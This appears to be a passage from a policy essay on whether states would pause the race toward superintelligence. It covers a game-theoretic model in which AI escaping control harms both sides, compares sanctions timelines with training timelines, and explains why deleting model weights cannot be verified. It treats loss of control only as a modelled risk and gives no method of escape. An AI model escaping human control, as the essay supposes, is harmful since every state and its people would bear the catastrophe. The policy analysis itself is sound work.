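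Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the AI escapes control, both states suffer harm C, which can exceed the value of winning. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing this, while a winner that paused has none. Racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning, from 50 to about 82 percent for two equal states in one of the paper's settings.

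A state whose rival pauses does better by pausing too when

C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B, the boost from racing, equals (1 − s) / σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the rival races, pausing is still better when

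C ≥ s × W / (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two equal states, these formulas give the thresholds below. A value of 1.6 means the government must regard catastrophe as at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
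| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Under the assumptions in the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to race otherwise. Inspectors might help more than sanctions in that range, because neither state wants to cheat on a rival that is really pausing.

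If the states are unequal and the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, then for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A coalition in that position would need to deter the laggard.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that self-interest can favour a moratorium when governments are sufficiently afraid of losing control, and that less fear is needed when the prize is smaller or there is more uncertainty. The result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk, which they chose as a compromise between surveys in which researchers gave extinction a median chance of around 5 percent and surveys with higher figures for other disasters. At 5 percent, the 1.6 in the top row rises to 2.9.

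The model also understates what states would give up in a long halt. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins the prize safely. A halt lasting decades would delay the prize for both, which might matter a great deal to a leader who expects only a few more years in office. The game has a single move and no way to detect cheating, and it assumes that both governments fear catastrophe equally.

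Real governments may not be very worried about superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is growing, and cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. They also cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone shows it to be safe. But much of their evidence that officials are worried dates from 2023 and 2024, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

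The model contains no sanctions, but a penalty for racing is easy to add. The figures here are for two equal states in the top row, with the rival pausing and the project's cost ignored. A government that thinks catastrophe is no worse than losing the race (C = 0) will cheat unless it expects a penalty worth about 20 percent of the prize. If it thinks catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), about 7 percent is enough. For a prize of $10 trillion, those penalties are roughly $1.95 trillion and $720 billion, so the $1.2 trillion threat would deter only the more fearful government. Persuading a government of the danger can therefore reduce the penalty needed to deter it.

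### Years of pressure, months of training

Sanctions on nuclear programmes have usually taken years to change a government's policy, when they changed it at all.

| Target | Pressure begins | Change of policy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | American warnings, 1975 | Cancelled its reprocessing plant, January 1976 | About a year or less |
| Taiwan | American warning, 1976 | Promised to stop that September, but ended the work only in 1988 | Months for the promise, 12 years for the result |
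| Libya | UN sanctions, 1992 | Surrendered the Lockerbie suspects in 1999 and its weapons programmes in 2003 | 7 and 11 years |
| Iran | American threat to foreign banks, 2010 | Interim nuclear agreement, November 2013 | About 3 years |
| Pakistan | American aid cut, 1979 | None before its 1998 tests | No success in 19 years |
| North Korea | UN sanctions, 2006 | None by December 2026 | No success in 20 years |

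The choice of start dates involves some judgment. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) lists American measures against Iran starting with the oil embargo of November 1979, including controls on weapons-related goods in 1994. Counting from 1994, the interim agreement took 19 years instead of three. South Korea and Taiwan, which responded fastest, both depended on the United States. Lopez's estimate that successful sanctions mostly work within two and a half years is about as optimistic as this record supports.

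AI projects move faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Finke, also using Epoch AI's data, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site at 12 months. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. By late 2025, Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 runs of that size a month, or about one every 31 hours.

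| Stage of a frontier project | Time | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Building one of the largest sites | Under two years | Construction, permits, new power lines |
| Building a frontier site at the fastest pace so far | About 4 months | The same signs, with less warning |
| Training GPT-4 originally | 90 to 100 days | Heavy, steady use of electricity |
| Training a GPT-4-sized model at the largest site of late 2025 | Just over a day | Probably nothing unusual |

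Developers have used most of their extra computing power to train larger models, so their training runs have become longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It judges that runs of more than nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. But even a nine-month run is much shorter than two and a half years.

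Suppose a state with a $1 trillion economy already owns 100,000 H100s and starts training on the day sanctions begin. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations. At the speed the MIRI drafters assume, the state could match it in 58 days. Doubling that to allow for faults and restarts gives just under four months.

If sanctions cost the state 3.3 percent of GDP a year, the average in Hufbauer and colleagues' successful cases, it would lose about $11 billion by the time the model is ready. It would probably lose less, because sanctions take time to have their full effect. Iran's oil exports, for example, took two years to fall by half. By the end of Lopez's two and a half years, the state could finish seven models of this size.

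Sanctions could still deter this government if it expected them to continue after training ended. Three years of sanctions, about as long as the United States kept most of its penalties on India after the 1998 nuclear tests, would cost around $100 billion, and ten years would cost $330 billion. But coalition members would lose trade as well, and they would have less reason to accept that loss once the model existed.

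### Why a finished model cannot be taken back

Libya could prove it had disarmed by sending its centrifuges to Tennessee, but a government that deletes a model has no comparable proof to offer. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying them over a ten-gigabit connection takes under 15 minutes.

Training also leaves copies in many places, because developers spread the weights over many chips and regularly save the unfinished model in case a run fails. Even complete logs could miss a copy, since someone might extract the weights by measuring the chips' power use or other physical signals, which the developer could do more easily than an outside thief. Barnett says that verifying a model's deletion is an unsolved problem.

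A chip embargo is also much less effective once training is over. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run one copy. Barnett therefore thinks that governments would have to inspect even small clusters to contain a dangerous model. He argues that governments can strengthen weak enforcement later, but that creating a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse.

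This also weakens the promise that a state which complies will escape sanctions. Suppose the government in the example deletes its model. The coalition cannot confirm that no copy survives, so it has reason to keep the sanctions. The government has reason to expect this and therefore to refuse. The coalition could instead demand something that inspectors can check, such as sealing the chips or letting monitors see what they run. It would then be offering sanctions relief in exchange for limits on the model's use rather than its deletion.

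The short timetable can also encourage states to rush. MIRI acknowledges that a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before others stop it may "dash for the finish line". Other states would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

### Penalties agreed in advance

If sanctions take years to work and training takes months, a coalition has to act before training begins. Barnett also recommends acting early, because nobody knows in advance how capable a model will be or how many untracked chips are too many. Governments may therefore learn only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return.

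Chip purchases and construction give the earliest warnings. Only a few companies could fill an order for 100,000 H100s. Analysts at Epoch AI follow data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, but new images and filings arrive irregularly. A secretive government would publish no permits, so the coalition would have to rely more on satellites and spies. If a site took a year to build, penalties triggered by the start of construction would have a year longer to work than those triggered by training.

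Members would have to agree on the penalties beforehand, because negotiations that began after they saw a building site could take most of that year. The middle-power proposal would punish breaches related to research, and a coalition would gain more time by also penalizing purchases and construction. Governments might still waive the penalties, as Washington did for Pakistan and India.

Early triggers also lead to sanctions on innocent projects, which raises r in the deterrence formula. A government that expects punishment for building any large site has less to lose by building a forbidden one. A coalition could limit this by responding to a trigger with a demand for inspection and imposing sanctions only if the government refuses. A compliant state could then clear itself, if it trusted the inspectors.

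Time also limits agreements between the leading powers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers Plan A, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035, once AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. The paper argues that a pause holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other, and that this response window shrinks. Between equally capable countries, the pause depends on whether cheating would open a lead at least as long as the time needed for a decisive result. If the response window is six months, sanctions that take three years to work are useless, however severe they are.

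Chips that enforce the rules themselves could shorten the window further. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines devices that would let chips enforce an agreement or help inspectors verify it. With enforcement by the chips, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions could race ahead while its rivals were still removing them from their own chips. The paper therefore predicts that agreements based on verification would be more stable, provided the verification works.

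Notice periods involve a similar choice. Finke recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, so that they can respond if an outsider acquires enough chips to catch up. But four months would give the remaining members hardly any time to pressure a state that was leaving to race. The twelve months that Scher and colleagues propose would give them more time.

### Staying at the front

One reply to the argument from speed is that a single finished model does not keep a state ahead for long. The largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 300,000 by June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centre's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year over a similar period, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The state in the example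 could match Grok 4 in four months, but it would soon need several times as many chips to match the leaders again.

If nine months is the practical limit for a training run, lengthening runs would solve this problem only temporarily. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from running chips for longer, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will depend even more on buying new chips. A government that expects AI's benefits to come gradually, through better products and services each year, therefore has much to lose from a chip embargo even after it has trained its first forbidden model.

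The reply is much weaker against a government that expects dominance. Such a government may think that one sufficiently capable model could take over AI research and find better algorithms without many more chips, a possibility Barnett also takes seriously. The reply is also weaker under a halt like MIRI's, because there would be no advancing frontier to keep up with.
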